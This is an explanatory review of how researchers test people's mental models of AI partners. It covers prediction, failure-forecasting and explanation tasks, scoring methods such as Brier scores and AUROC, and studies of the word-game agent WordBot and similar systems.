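# Testing what people have learned about an AI partner: predicting its moves, forecasting its failures and explaining its behaviour

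## What is a mental model of an AI partner, and why test it?

A mental model of an AI partner is a person's working beliefs about how an AI agent behaves, what it can do and where it fails. People form these beliefs, mostly without meaning to, whenever they play a game with an agent, take its advice or give it work. Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and machine learning study how accurate the beliefs are. They ask people to predict what the agent will do, forecast when it will go wrong or explain why it acted as it did, then compare the answers with the agent's behaviour.

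In Passcode, a cooperative word game, one partner gives one-word hints and the other guesses a secret word. Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, had 89 online players each play five or ten rounds with WordBot, an AI agent that gave the hints. A researcher could show someone who has just played ten rounds a new secret word, "paris", and ask which hints WordBot will give. A player who pictures WordBot as a well-read friend might say "france" or "eiffel". WordBot's actual hints were "city", "usa" and "plant".

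Knowing how WordBot was built would not have helped the player much. The agent had access to a commonsense knowledge graph, a large database of linked facts, which covered France, the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, but its hints mentioned none of them. To do better, the player would have needed to notice, over ten rounds, how WordBot tends to handle words like this one.

### Mental models and conceptual models

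Much of the vocabulary comes from *Some Observations on Mental Models*, a 1983 chapter by the cognitive scientist Donald Norman about people and everyday machines. Norman distinguishes the machine, or target system t, from two descriptions of it. The conceptual model, C(t), is an accurate, consistent and complete account drawn up by teachers, designers or scientists. The mental model, M(t), is what the user believes about the machine, and it develops through use. Researchers can't inspect M(t) directly, so they reconstruct it from what people say and do, and the result is a model of the user's model, C(M(t)). In experiments on AI partners, researchers check people's answers against the conceptual model.

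Norman watched people work with calculators, text editors, digital watches and cameras, and found their understanding "surprisingly meager". Their mental models were incomplete and unstable. People forgot the details of devices they had not used for a while, and mixed up similar devices. They had trouble "running" a model in their heads to work out what would happen next. They kept habits that they themselves called superstitions, and preferred pressing extra buttons to thinking harder.

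The calculator users show how an inaccurate mental model can persist. They pressed the clear key several times before each new problem on every calculator they used, although only one of the three types needed clearing at that point. The belief behind the habit was false for the other two types, but the habit worked on every machine and spared people from remembering which ones needed it. People build mental models for use and have little reason to revise a false belief that causes no problems. A player can likewise win rounds with WordBot while misunderstanding it, so a good score does not by itself prove that the player's model is accurate.

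A calculator's manual comes close to a conceptual model, but a trained agent has no such manual, so Gero and colleagues had to write one for WordBot by analysing its play as well as its design. They report that WordBot carries nothing over from one round to the next and rarely changes its hints in response to a wrong guess. Its competence varies by topic. It gave bad hints 35% of the time for places and 11% of the time for food, and its training data contained no pop culture. Its hints are synonyms 29% of the time and antonyms 11% of the time, and when a word has several senses, its hints reflect several of them.

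This account describes behaviour and says almost nothing about the neural network inside. Researchers call beliefs about how a system behaves a functional model, and beliefs about how it works internally a structural model. In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026) reviewed 88 studies of people's mental models of AI and found that these two categories no longer cover the field, since some studies also look at the analogies people draw or their tendency to treat the AI as a kind of person. Prediction tests mainly concern functional models, since someone can predict what WordBot will do without knowing what a neural network is.

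### Where an agent's quirks come from

The person has to learn the agent's policy, the rule that links each situation to the action the agent takes there. The policy is written π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. If each situation has one action with probability 1, the agent always does the same thing in the same situation, and a person could in principle predict it perfectly. A stochastic agent may act differently on two visits to the same situation. If its most likely action there has a probability of 0.6, even someone who knows the policy exactly can expect to be right only 60% of the time.

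Modern agents usually learn their policies through training rather than having them written by hand. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to more reward. It often trains with copies of itself, and together they can develop private conventions, which are patterns of behaviour that give an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. In the card game Hanabi, where players cannot see their own cards and depend on hints from one another, agents trained this way can score well together but fail with partners trained separately.

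In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) measure such conventions in Hanabi agents of five levels, each free to read more into past moves than the level below. For every card played, a program computed the chance of failure given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The lowest level failed 1.57 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted, and the highest level 21.68 points less often. For human players from an online community that teaches its own conventions, the difference was 26.16 points, and much of their advantage came from hints that point to a card other than the one they touch. No level of the agents learned to use such hints, so a person who expects them from one of these agents will probably misread it.

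A language model's policy maps the text so far to probabilities for the next piece of text. The system usually picks at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. The model's quirks come from the text it learned from and from later training on rewarded answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one quirk to its source. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The cause was a reward intended to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to favour answers with creature words over answers to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, but the habit also spread to answers outside it. The quirk was harmless, but no user could have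 deduced it from a description of the product, and OpenAI took months to find the source.

### From human teammates to a "theory of AI's mind"

Interest in predicting a partner predates AI partners. According to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2022), Converse, Cannon-Bowers and Salas proposed shared mental models in 1993 as a way to study team training. They hypothesised that teammates who hold similar models of the task and of each other can anticipate one another's needs and actions, and therefore perform better. Later work supports this. In a field study of 71 military combat teams, for example, the similarity of members' models predicted how well the team performed.

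People's mental models can be similar without being accurate, though. Sometimes similarity is enough, as when people meet in a corridor and need only agree on which side to pass. But a crew can be wrong about how its aircraft flies even if all its members agree. Most beliefs about an AI agent can be wrong in the same way, because there is a fact about what the agent does. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) judges that human-AI teams will not outperform people or AI systems working alone unless the people can, among other things, understand and predict the AI.

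Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues had already proposed research on this idea in *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017). In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and intentions to others and to recognise that these may differ from one's own. AI researchers had put more effort into helping machines understand people. Chandrasekaran and colleagues argued that people also need a "theory of AI's mind", a sense of an agent's strengths, weaknesses and quirks, though they did not expect lay people to understand how it works internally.

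Their own agent answered questions about photographs, and it had habits that a partner could learn to recognise. It often answered "2" to questions beginning "How many", and "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana, whatever the picture showed. They tested how well people understood the agent by asking them to predict whether it would get a given question right and, separately, exactly what it would answer.

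### Three ways to probe a mental model

Researchers have many methods for finding out what people believe about a system. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, list interviews, thinking aloud, free drawing, card sorting and prediction tests, and point out that these methods rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes their results hard to compare. Action prediction, failure forecasting and explanation are best suited to checking against the agent's behaviour. The "paris" round can illustrate all three.

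In action prediction, a person says what the agent will do or answer next before seeing it. There are so many possible words that a player is unlikely to guess "plant" by luck, so one who predicts it correctly has probably learned something specific about WordBot. Correctly predicting "city" is weaker evidence, because many people would give that hint themselves, and a player could reach it by imagining their own move without thinking about WordBot. Wrong predictions are also hard to interpret. A player who predicts "eiffel" may overestimate WordBot's knowledge, or may have a sound general picture of WordBot that happened to fail on this word. Even so, Chandrasekaran and colleagues regard predicting the exact answer as the more demanding test, since it requires knowing the agent's quirks as well as its weaknesses.

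To forecast failures, a person only has to predict whether WordBot will give a bad hint for "paris". This is close to the decision people make at work when they either accept an AI's recommendation or check it. They need to know the AI's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines this boundary as a function f that assigns "true" or "false" to each input x and output h(x), according to whether the output is correct for that input.

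The error boundary differs from the decision boundary, which separates cases by what the AI answers. For example, a classifier might advise a doctor on which patients to place in a costly outpatient programme. Its decision boundary separates the patients it recommends from those it does not, while its error boundary separates the patients it judges correctly from those it misjudges. In the simplest version, the doctor's mental model is another function, m(x′), which marks the inputs on which the doctor trusts the classifier. Here x′ stands for the features the doctor can see, which may differ from the classifier's. For instance, the doctor may know that a patient skips medication even though the health record omits this.

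A mental model of an AI partner can be too general or too specific. In one game run by Bansal and colleagues, the AI made mistakes on small circles. A player who distrusts it on every small shape has over-generalised, while one who distrusts it only on small red circles has fitted the belief too closely to the cases seen so far.

We learn little from a single forecast, because a coin toss would be right half the time. Someone who correctly forecasts a failure also may not know what the failure will look like. And knowing an agent's weak topic is not enough to predict each case. Roughly two-thirds of WordBot's hints about places were acceptable, so a player who has correctly learned that it is weak on geography will still be wrong about many individual hints.

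For an explanation, the person sees what the agent did and says why. One player might suggest that WordBot offered "plant" because earlier wrong guesses had steered it away from cities. This explanation fits poorly with the conceptual model, in which WordBot rarely reacts to guesses, and it exposes a false belief that a prediction alone might not have revealed. Another player might suggest that WordBot mixes the senses of a word, since Paris is also a town in Texas and a genus of plants. This is compatible with the conceptual model, but so is the simpler view that WordBot gives poor hints for places, and three hints are not enough to decide between them.

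Researchers can therefore learn about people's reasons from their explanations, but explanations are hard to mark. They also depend on introspection, which Andrews and colleagues note is not fully reliable. The questions can also change the beliefs being studied. A player who has never thought about WordBot's memory may start to when a researcher asks about it.

### Accuracy, confidence and the trouble with ratings

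The accuracy of a mental model is separate from whether its holder knows how accurate it is. Suppose two players each predict twenty of WordBot's moves and get twelve (60%) right. If one was about 60% sure of each prediction and the other was 95% sure, only the first has a realistic idea of how far to rely on their own predictions.

Norman treated this feeling of certainty as part of the mental model, and observed that people often doubt knowledge that is complete and correct. Unwarranted certainty can do more damage than unwarranted doubt. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in a project's .gitignore list, which tells version-control software what to leave out. The programmer may then unintentionally send sensitive data to an outside company. A less certain programmer might have checked first.

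Having people rate a statement such as "I understood my partner" is easier than testing them, but the rating doesn't show whether their understanding is correct. A player who expects "eiffel" and a player who expects "plant" can both tick "strongly agree". Many researchers have still used roughly this method. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, found that few evaluations of explainable AI had looked at mental models directly, and that those that did relied on self-reports or interviews after the experiment.

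The rating measures perceived predictability, the degree to which people feel able to predict the system. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, found that extra randomness in a system made people's predictions worse without lowering that feeling. The feeling is still worth recording because, according to Andrews and colleagues, human team members' belief that they understand one another goes along with better performance. But a researcher also needs people's actual predictions to find out whether the feeling is justified. Mueller and colleagues saw promise in tasks where people predict the AI's output and then talk through their reasoning in an interview.

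## How is a test of someone's mental model built and scored?

A test has to let people learn something about the agent and then stop before showing its next move. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, built a small strategy game for this purpose. Their agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants and must attack something in one of them. Larger strategy games allow so many moves that spectators notice different decisions, which makes their answers hard to compare. With only four quadrants, all 124 participants could face the same 14 decisions.

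Participants first completed a tutorial with three practice decisions. For each decision after that, they saw the map, said what they thought the agent would attack and why, and submitted their answer before seeing the agent's choice.

Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, gave people more time to watch the AI before testing them. The 86 participants watched an agent called Sky play three games of a variant of noughts and crosses, on a board of 36 squares where four in a row wins. In another game, play paused after each side's first move, and participants predicted which square Sky would take next. They could look back at earlier moves but could not advance the game until they had answered.

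In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues recommend asking for a confidence rating and a free-form explanation with each prediction. The rating separates a lucky guess from a firm belief. The explanation helps to show whether a correct prediction came from knowing Sky or just from knowing the game. They also suggest counterfactual questions, such as why the agent would not do something else. Explanations can also be partly visual. In the Pac-Man experiment of *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted Pac-Man's next move, circled the parts of a printed screenshot that they thought had influenced it, and then said why.

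After each prediction, the researcher can reveal the agent's move or withhold it. Revealing it resembles ordinary play, where people see what their partner does and adjust. But by the tenth prediction the person has seen nine of the agent's moves, so the total score mixes what they knew at the start with how quickly they learn. A final set of new cases without feedback avoids this, because the person's beliefs change little during the set and they can't score well by remembering earlier answers. Neither of the two board-and-map experiments ended with such a set, so learning during the test could have affected their scores, although Anderson and colleagues found no sign that predictions improved over the 14 decisions. A questionnaire on perceived predictability can come last, where it cannot influence the predictions.

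### Collecting and marking explanations

Researchers can collect explanations by having people think aloud as they play. Gero and colleagues did this with 11 people at IBM, who played with WordBot alone or in pairs, before running their larger online experiment. They sorted 100 relevant remarks into ten categories, including what the agent knows, what it remembers and how it uses synonyms and antonyms. One player doubted that the AI would know that nail polish smells. The categories then guided the questions in the online survey, so that they covered things players had wondered about.

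Thinking aloud produces rich material, but Hoffman and colleagues warn that transcribing and analysing it takes a long time. Researchers can instead interview people afterwards, perhaps while showing them a replay. This doesn't interrupt the game, but people may misremember their reasons or make up tidier ones.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Humans' ALMANAC*, combined the two approaches to record what people believe about a partner during play. Their dataset covers 25 pairs of people, with no AI partner. The pairs did the Map Task, in which a guide describes a route by text chat and a follower tries to draw it on a map. When the drawing was 25%, 50% and 75% complete, the software prompted the players to say briefly what the team was trying to do, what their partner intended and what they themselves were thinking. Each checkpoint took 10 to 20 seconds.

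Straight after the session, the players reviewed their own actions one at a time. For each action, they saw a screenshot and their nearest checkpoint answer, recorded a spoken explanation and answered four multiple-choice questions. In one of these, they reported what they had thought of their partner at that moment, with options including that the partner understood, had probably understood, was waiting for more information, had misunderstood or had given no clear signal. This produced 2,987 actions labelled with the player's beliefs.

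To check these later accounts, Chen and colleagues measured how close they were in meaning to the checkpoint answers. The average similarity was 0.43 when both came from the same person, and 0.33 when the later account came from someone else at the same point in the task. The later accounts therefore reflect something specific to each person. However, people saw their own checkpoint answers on screen as reminders, so some of the similarity may come from repetition.

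ALMANAC records beliefs without marking them right or wrong. Since both partners describe their thinking, a researcher could compare what the guide believed about the follower with what the follower reported. With an AI partner, the researcher would have to compare the person's beliefs with the log of the AI's actions.

Scoring a test requires an answer key and a consistent way to apply it. At the end of the session, Anderson and colleagues asked participants to describe how the tank agent made its decisions. Two researchers independently applied 18 codes to 20% of the answers. Their agreement exceeded 80% on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of codes both researchers assigned by the number at least one of them assigned. One of the two then coded the remaining answers.

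A rubric turned the codes into a score. Each of four basic concepts, such as the agent's aim of maximising its score, earned 25%. Participants gained a little extra for finer points, such as saying that the agent cared about its *future* score, and lost a little for errors, such as saying that it tried to preserve its own health. The sizes of these bonuses and deductions are a matter of judgement, but changing them made little difference to the comparisons between groups. Agreement between coders shows only that they applied the rubric consistently. If the rubric leaves out something true about the agent, neither coder will give credit for it.

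Hoffman and colleagues describe a more mechanical method, which breaks an expert's explanation into separate statements and counts how many of them the user also makes. Their example is a car's cruise control, which an expert explains in six statements. Someone who makes three of them would score 50% for completeness, and any false statements they add would not change that score.

They also propose a quicker exercise called ShadowBox Lite. The person reads a question, such as how cruise control works, and a proposed answer, then lists what is good and bad about the answer. They then compare their list with an expert's. The researcher avoids a long interview, and the person may notice a gap in their own understanding. However, the person's list may cover only part of what they believe.

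Schrills and Franke (2020) point out in *How to Answer Why* that a count of correct predictions cannot show which belief caused the wrong ones. The person may have missed something the system uses, included something it ignores, or connected the right things in the wrong way. They propose a test with a mock medical AI whose rules the researchers write. After seeing patient profiles and the AI's diagnoses, participants rebuild the rules by choosing conditions from a list and saying whether each combination makes the diagnosis more or less likely. The researcher then counts correct elements, missing elements and correct connections. This works because the researchers know the exact rules, which they rarely do for a trained agent.

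People can also do well on one measure and badly on another. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behaviour, and another study in which people controlled a simulated factory process well with a limited or incorrect understanding of it. They therefore advise using more than one method. One method can be to analyse how people play. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues that gameplay data can reveal players' beliefs alongside what they consciously report.

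### Giving credit for near misses

The simplest score for action prediction is the share of correct answers. It works badly when there are many possible moves, because almost everyone may be wrong. Of the 86 people who predicted Sky's moves, ten got the first one right, three got the second and three got the third. About nine in ten predicted the fourth, which was a winning move. A question that nearly everyone gets right, or nearly everyone gets wrong, is little help in telling who understands the agent better.

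Koujalgi and colleagues instead gave partial credit based on how highly the agent, Sky, rated the predicted square. Sky estimates a value for every square, equal to its chance of winning minus its chance of losing, and takes the square with the highest value. *Loss in rank* is the number of places the predicted square ranks below Sky's choice. *Loss in value* is the difference between the two squares' values.

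Sky's values for its best and second-best squares were 0.2118 and 0.2009 at the first prediction, and 0.2438 and 0.2011 at the second. Someone who named the second-best square had a loss in rank of 1 both times, but the loss in value was 0.0109 the first time and 0.0427 the second. The first mistake is more forgivable because Sky's values for the two squares differed so little.

These scores need an agent that rates its options, because a near miss can't be graded if the agent outputs only a single move. They also give partial credit to someone who understands the game but has learned nothing about Sky, since the squares that Sky ranks highly tend to be good moves. The finer scoring helped only a little. Right-or-wrong scoring showed no significant differences between groups who had seen different explanations of Sky's play, while scoring by loss in rank showed one, on one of the four predictions.

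### Scoring forecasts of failure

Failure forecasts have only two possible answers, but the percentage of correct forecasts can mislead here too. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80 of 100 rounds. Player A always forecasts success and is right in 80% of rounds. This is the baseline, since it takes no knowledge of any particular round. Player B flags 30 rounds as likely failures, and 15 of those do fail. The other 70 rounds include 5 failures and 65 successes, so B is also right in 80 of 100 rounds.

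A and B have equal scores, but A catches none of the 20 failures, while B catches 15 and raises 15 false alarms. Someone who flagged 30 rounds at random would catch about 6 failures.

Whether B's forecasts are more useful depends on how much time each kind of mistake wastes. Suppose that checking a flagged round takes one minute and always fixes any failure there, while a missed failure wastes ten minutes. A then loses 200 minutes and B loses 80, with 30 spent on checks and 50 lost to missed failures. If a missed failure wastes only one minute, A loses 20 minutes and B loses 35, so not checking at all would be better.

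B's advantage is in discrimination, which is how well forecasts separate failures from successes. A common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure received a higher forecast of failure than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. A scores 0.50, the same as guessing, because A gives every round the same forecast. B scores 0.78, where 1 is perfect separation.

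If the players give probabilities, the researcher can also compute a Brier score, the mean squared error of the forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of rounds, pᵢ is the forecast probability of success in round i, and oᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower scores are better. If A says 80% every time, each of the 80 successes contributes 0.2² = 0.04 and each of the 20 failures contributes 0.8² = 0.64, so the average is 0.16. If A said 100% every time, the score would worsen to 0.20.

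Suppose B forecasts a 50% chance of success on each of the 30 flagged rounds and 93% on each of the other 70. The flagged rounds each contribute 0.25, for a total of 7.5. The other rounds contribute about 4.6 in total, nearly all of it from the 5 failures that B missed. The average over all 100 rounds is about 0.12, roughly a quarter below A's score.

Both players are well calibrated, because their confidence matches how often the agent succeeds. A says 80%, and the agent succeeds 80% of the time. B says 50% on rounds where the agent succeeds half the time, and 93% on rounds where it succeeds 65 times out of 70. Someone can therefore be well calibrated, as A is, without being able to tell which rounds the agent is more likely to fail.

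The reverse can also happen. Player C might flag the same 30 rounds as B but give them a 10% chance of success and the others 99%.

| Player | Stated chance of success | Accuracy | Failures caught | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on every round | 80% | 0 of 20 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| B | 50% on 30 rounds, 93% on 70 | 80% | 15 of 20 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| C | 10% on 30 rounds, 99% on 70 | 80% | 15 of 20 | 0.78 | 0.17 |

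C separates the rounds exactly as well as B does, but is so overconfident that its Brier score is worse than A's. The Brier score reflects both discrimination and calibration, so a researcher who reports only this score cannot tell whether a poor forecaster lacks knowledge of the agent or is overconfident.

### What can distort a score

When asked to predict an agent's move, people may instead give the move they would make themselves, or simply the right answer. Some participants' explanations of their predictions for the agent Sky suggest this. One gave little reason for choosing a square except that it was a possible "good" move, and another found it hard "to think like agent Sky". A researcher can ask people for their own move first, or give the same cases to people who have never seen the agent. The score of those who have never seen it shows how well someone can predict its moves from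 general knowledge of the game. The most informative cases are those in which the agent does something a sensible person would not.

Hoffman and colleagues report that explaining something to oneself improves understanding, so people who must justify every prediction may end up with better mental models than ordinary users. They note that questioning a representative group of 10 to 12 participants can be enough. A researcher can then compare this group's later predictions with those of people who played without being questioned.

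The choice of cases can raise or lower people's scores. In the tank game, at least 75% of those who saw no explanations predicted the agent correctly at four of the 14 decisions. At some other decisions, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. A test with only the easy decisions or only the hard ones would have given the same people very different scores. Hoffman and colleagues therefore ask for a clear rationale for the choice of cases.

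The share of failures in a test also affects accuracy, even when the players' knowledge stays the same. If half the rounds are failures, Player A's accuracy drops from 80% to 50%. Player B, who still catches 75% of failures and recognises 81% of successes, drops only to 78%. Scores on short tests depend heavily on luck. Someone who is right 60% of the time in the long run can easily get anything from 8 to 16 right out of 20.

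An agent that chooses its moves with some randomness limits how well anyone can predict it. If it plays its most common move 70% of the time, the best possible accuracy is 70%, which a person reaches by naming that move every time. People who try to imitate the agent's variety do worse. With two possible moves, someone who names the more common one 70% of the time and the other 30% of the time will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Probability forecasts have a limit too, since a person who correctly says 70% every time still averages a Brier score of 0.21. Researchers can estimate these limits by running the agent many times from the same position, so that they don't mistake the agent's randomness for a person's ignorance.

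### Hard tasks and failing attempts

An agent's behaviour can vary randomly, so it may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. A person forecasting failures can therefore know which tasks are hard without being able to tell which attempt will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in software that predicts the failures of language-model agents. The study tested no human forecasters, but the same problem applies to scoring people's forecasts.

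Their simplest example uses two programming tasks, each of which the same agent attempted ten times. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second task once. Suppose a predictor never looks at the attempts and gives each one a 10% chance of failure on the first task and a 90% chance on the second. Its AUROC over all 20 attempts is 0.90, which looks excellent, but within either task it is 0.50 because all ten attempts get the same forecast.

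The problem is even harder to see in large collections of tasks, because nearly all comparisons between a failure and a success involve different tasks or different agents. In a collection of about 80,000 coding runs, a predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task reached an AUROC of 0.945 overall, but exactly 0.50 among attempts by the same model at the same task. Software that monitored the runs did little better on this second measure, with early scores of about 0.50 to 0.55. In one set of coding tasks, stopping failing attempts early would have been worthwhile only at scores of around 0.84 to 0.93.

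The signal grew as runs went on, from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten in the large coding collection. Across 17 models in another collection, the failures of stronger models were generally harder to spot. The score was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.50 for the two strongest. If the same holds for human observers, they may learn little from watching a capable agent about whether its current attempt will succeed.

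Player B's 15 correct warnings could come from knowing which words WordBot finds hard or from noticing when a round is going wrong. B may have seen that WordBot is weak on places and flagged every place name, without seeing anything wrong in a particular round. To find out, a researcher would need an agent whose results vary between attempts at the same task. The researcher would show B the opening moves of several attempts, some successful and some not. If B cannot tell which attempts will fail, B can still decide which tasks to give the agent, but has no good basis for interrupting one attempt and letting another continue.

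## What do players of word-guessing games believe about their AI partner?

In Passcode, one player (the giver) gives hints and the other guesses, taking turns until the guess is right or the guesses run out. For example, the hint "toast" might lead to the guess "bread" (Gero, Ruis and colleagues, 2019, *Passcode*). The guesser has to work out what this particular giver would mean by "toast", so beliefs about the partner matter from the first hint.

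For their 2020 study, Gero and colleagues trained one agent for each role and concentrated on the giver, WordBot. They trained WordBot, a neural network, first on records of which words people associate with one another and then on the game itself through reinforcement learning. During play, it receives the state of the game and facts from the commonsense knowledge graph.

The researchers' conceptual model of WordBot has three parts. One of them, global behaviour, covers how it plays over a whole round or session. WordBot has no memory, rarely reacts to wrong guesses and follows no plan in the order of its hints. Suppose the target word is "paris" and a player sees "city", guesses "london" and then sees "usa". A human partner would probably mean "wrong country, try America", and the player might guess "chicago" next, but WordBot is more likely to have just given another word that its network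 links to "paris".

Knowledge distribution covers the topics WordBot handles well or badly, such as food and places. Local behaviour covers how a single hint relates to the secret word. In 4% of games, for example, WordBot gives at least one hint that has little to do with the word.

### What players said as they played

The 11 people who thought aloud played five games as giver and five as guesser, with up to ten guesses per word. Everyone had the same words in the same order. The most common remarks (18%) were about anomalies, meaning unexpected moves and the distress or distrust that followed. One player was confused by seeing both "chill" and "hectic".

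Players discussed patterns in the hints or guesses in 16% of remarks, synonyms and antonyms in 15%, and the AI's knowledge in 14%. Another 12% concerned the AI's memory or how much weight to give each clue, and 10% concerned one partner steering the other towards the word. Players wanted an explanation in 7% of remarks and drew on earlier games in 5%. Only 3% dealt with whether to talk about the AI as a person, and 2% with its point of view. In one of these cases, a player objected that nobody would offer "give" as a hint for "marriage", and a teammate replied, "Maybe a bot would."

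Players reacted to anomalies in opposite ways. Some thought they were stupid for not understanding a hint, or justified it even after seeing that it had not helped. Others blamed the AI at once and were slow to accept that they might have misread it. They often changed their minds when they learned the secret word. Some of the remarks, though, came from players who gave the hints and were therefore working with the guessing agent, not WordBot. The guessing agent behaves somewhat differently, and the conceptual model does not describe it.

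### What winners and losers believed

In the online study, the player was always the guesser and had up to five guesses per word. The words came from one of two lists, which the researchers had balanced for difficulty and topic. Afterwards, players rated statements about WordBot. Higher numbers in the table mean stronger agreement. Gero and colleagues called players "winners" if they won at least the median number of games, and "losers" if they won fewer.

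| Statement about WordBot | Conceptual model | Winners' mean | Losers' mean | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts hints based on guesses | Rarely | 3.9 | 4.6 | .02 |
| Remembers past games | No | 3.6 | 4.4 | .01 |
| Knows about pop culture | No | 3.7 | 4.3 | .16 |
| Knows about places | 35% of hints bad | 4.2 | 4.8 | .09 |
| Knows about food | 11% of hints bad | 4.4 | 4.8 | .26 |
| Gives many synonyms | 29% of the time | 5.0 | 5.1 | .62 |
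| Gives many antonyms | 11% of the time | 3.5 | 4.6 | .01 |

Players who lost were more inclined than winners to believe that WordBot adapted to their guesses and remembered earlier games, though it could do neither. They also overestimated how often it gave antonyms. Gero and colleagues describe winners as unsure or mildly doubtful about WordBot's memory and adaptation.

Neither winners nor losers seem to have noticed how uneven WordBot's knowledge was. WordBot gave bad hints about three times as often for places as for food, yet losers gave both topics the same average rating, and winners' averages differed by only 0.2. Gero and colleagues suggest that players may not have seen enough of the agent to judge. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) says the study found that poor players overestimated the agent's knowledge, but none of the three differences between winners' and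 losers' knowledge ratings was significant. The evidence is clearer for memory, adaptation and antonyms.

Playing ten rounds rather than five did not significantly change players' answers. With only 89 players, the study could have missed a small improvement, and it doesn't show what would happen after fifty rounds. The game also gave players little chance to discover that WordBot ignores guesses. To see this directly, they would have had to play the same word twice, make different guesses and get the same hints, but each player saw each word only once.

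### Did better beliefs win games?

An accurate mental model may have helped people win, since a player who knows that WordBot rarely reacts to guesses will not mistake "usa" for a correction and can look for a word that fits all the hints together. But the players filled in the survey after the games, so their results could have shaped their beliefs.

Players who lose a round see more hints, because a correct guess ends it. Each extra hint arrives straight after a wrong guess, so it can easily look like a response to that guess. Players who blamed themselves for losing may also have assumed that their partner knew what it was doing.

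More skilful or attentive players might both win more often and notice more about their partner. Gero and colleagues found that age, education, first language and familiarity with word games, machine learning or coding did not predict how often people won. This makes some versions of the explanation less likely, but they did not measure attention. Another possibility is that careless players guess badly and also tend to agree with any survey statement. Losers did give higher average ratings than winners to all seven statements, each of which credits WordBot with doing or knowing something. However, the two groups' ratings for synonyms were nearly identical, which counts against this explanation because a general habit of agreeing should have raised the losers' rating there too.

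The statistical evidence is also modest. A common correction for chance findings across seven comparisons lowers the threshold for significance from .05 to about .007, and the reported p-values of .01, .01 and .02 are all above that. Researchers could separate the explanations by telling a random half of players beforehand that WordBot ignores their guesses, and checking whether they win more. Giving other players easier words would show whether winning changes what people believe.

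The survey also did not test whether players could predict a hint. A player might correctly deny that WordBot has a memory and still expect the hint "eiffel" for "paris". The memory question has a right answer, but it is unclear how an agent with 11% bad hints should be rated on "knows about food", so the survey can show how winners and losers differed but not how accurate either group was.

### Crediting a machine with learning and intentions

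Players have credited other AI systems with abilities they may not have had. *I Want To See How Smart This AI Really Is* (Villareale, Harteveld and Zhu, 2022) studied iNNk, a drawing game in which the AI is an opponent. One person sketches a secret word, and a teammate tries to name it before a neural network does. The network was trained on 40 million drawings in 345 categories. Ten pairs of students who knew little or nothing about AI each played three matches, thinking aloud as they played and answering questions after each match.

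Six pairs began with what they already knew, such as how databases work, and four relied mainly on what happened in the game. Six pairs built on their earlier ideas about the AI, while the other four moved from one idea to the next. These differences can strongly affect what players conclude. For example, two pairs found that they could win by drawing upside down. One kept winning and concluded that the network could read drawings only the right way up. The other then lost once, wondered whether the network had learned, and by the end was comparing it to a chess program that studies its opponent's moves.

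The pair who suspected learning produced 11 ideas about the AI. Another pair produced only four, but these were more specific about how the network interpreted a drawing. Villareale and colleagues conclude that having more ideas doesn't necessarily mean having a better mental model. However, they did not score the ideas for accuracy, so the study shows how beliefs change but not which pairs ended up closer to the truth. Before the next match, the researchers also asked pairs to give up any strategy they thought was working, which encouraged new ideas but made it harder to keep testing old ones.

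In *It's our fault!*, Weitz, Vanderlyn and colleagues (2021) found that people could understand what an AI partner needed and still overestimate the partner. In their game, a player sees four puzzles on a spacecraft's control panel, and an AI system has the instructions but cannot see the panel. They have to solve the puzzles by text chat within a time limit. The system matches what the player types against hand-written patterns and gives a reason with every instruction. The researchers programmed it to make a wrong assumption in three of the four puzzles.

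All 117 players lost. Afterwards, 94% correctly described what information had been important to their partner, such as the colours and order of the buttons, and many realised that they had to phrase it in a particular way. Yet some attributed human motives to the system, and one suspected that it had deliberately misled them before giving the right directions too late. Players rated the system as intelligent and likeable but not especially human. In their own words, however, some called it "polite", "grumpy" or "frustrated", which the ratings alone would not have shown.

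When asked who had made mistakes, 58% blamed both sides, 28% blamed only themselves and 13% blamed only the AI. Since the researchers had built errors into most of the puzzles, many of those who blamed only themselves probably gave the AI too little blame. Gero and colleagues also heard some WordBot players blame themselves. Such self-blame could lead a losing player to overrate the agent.

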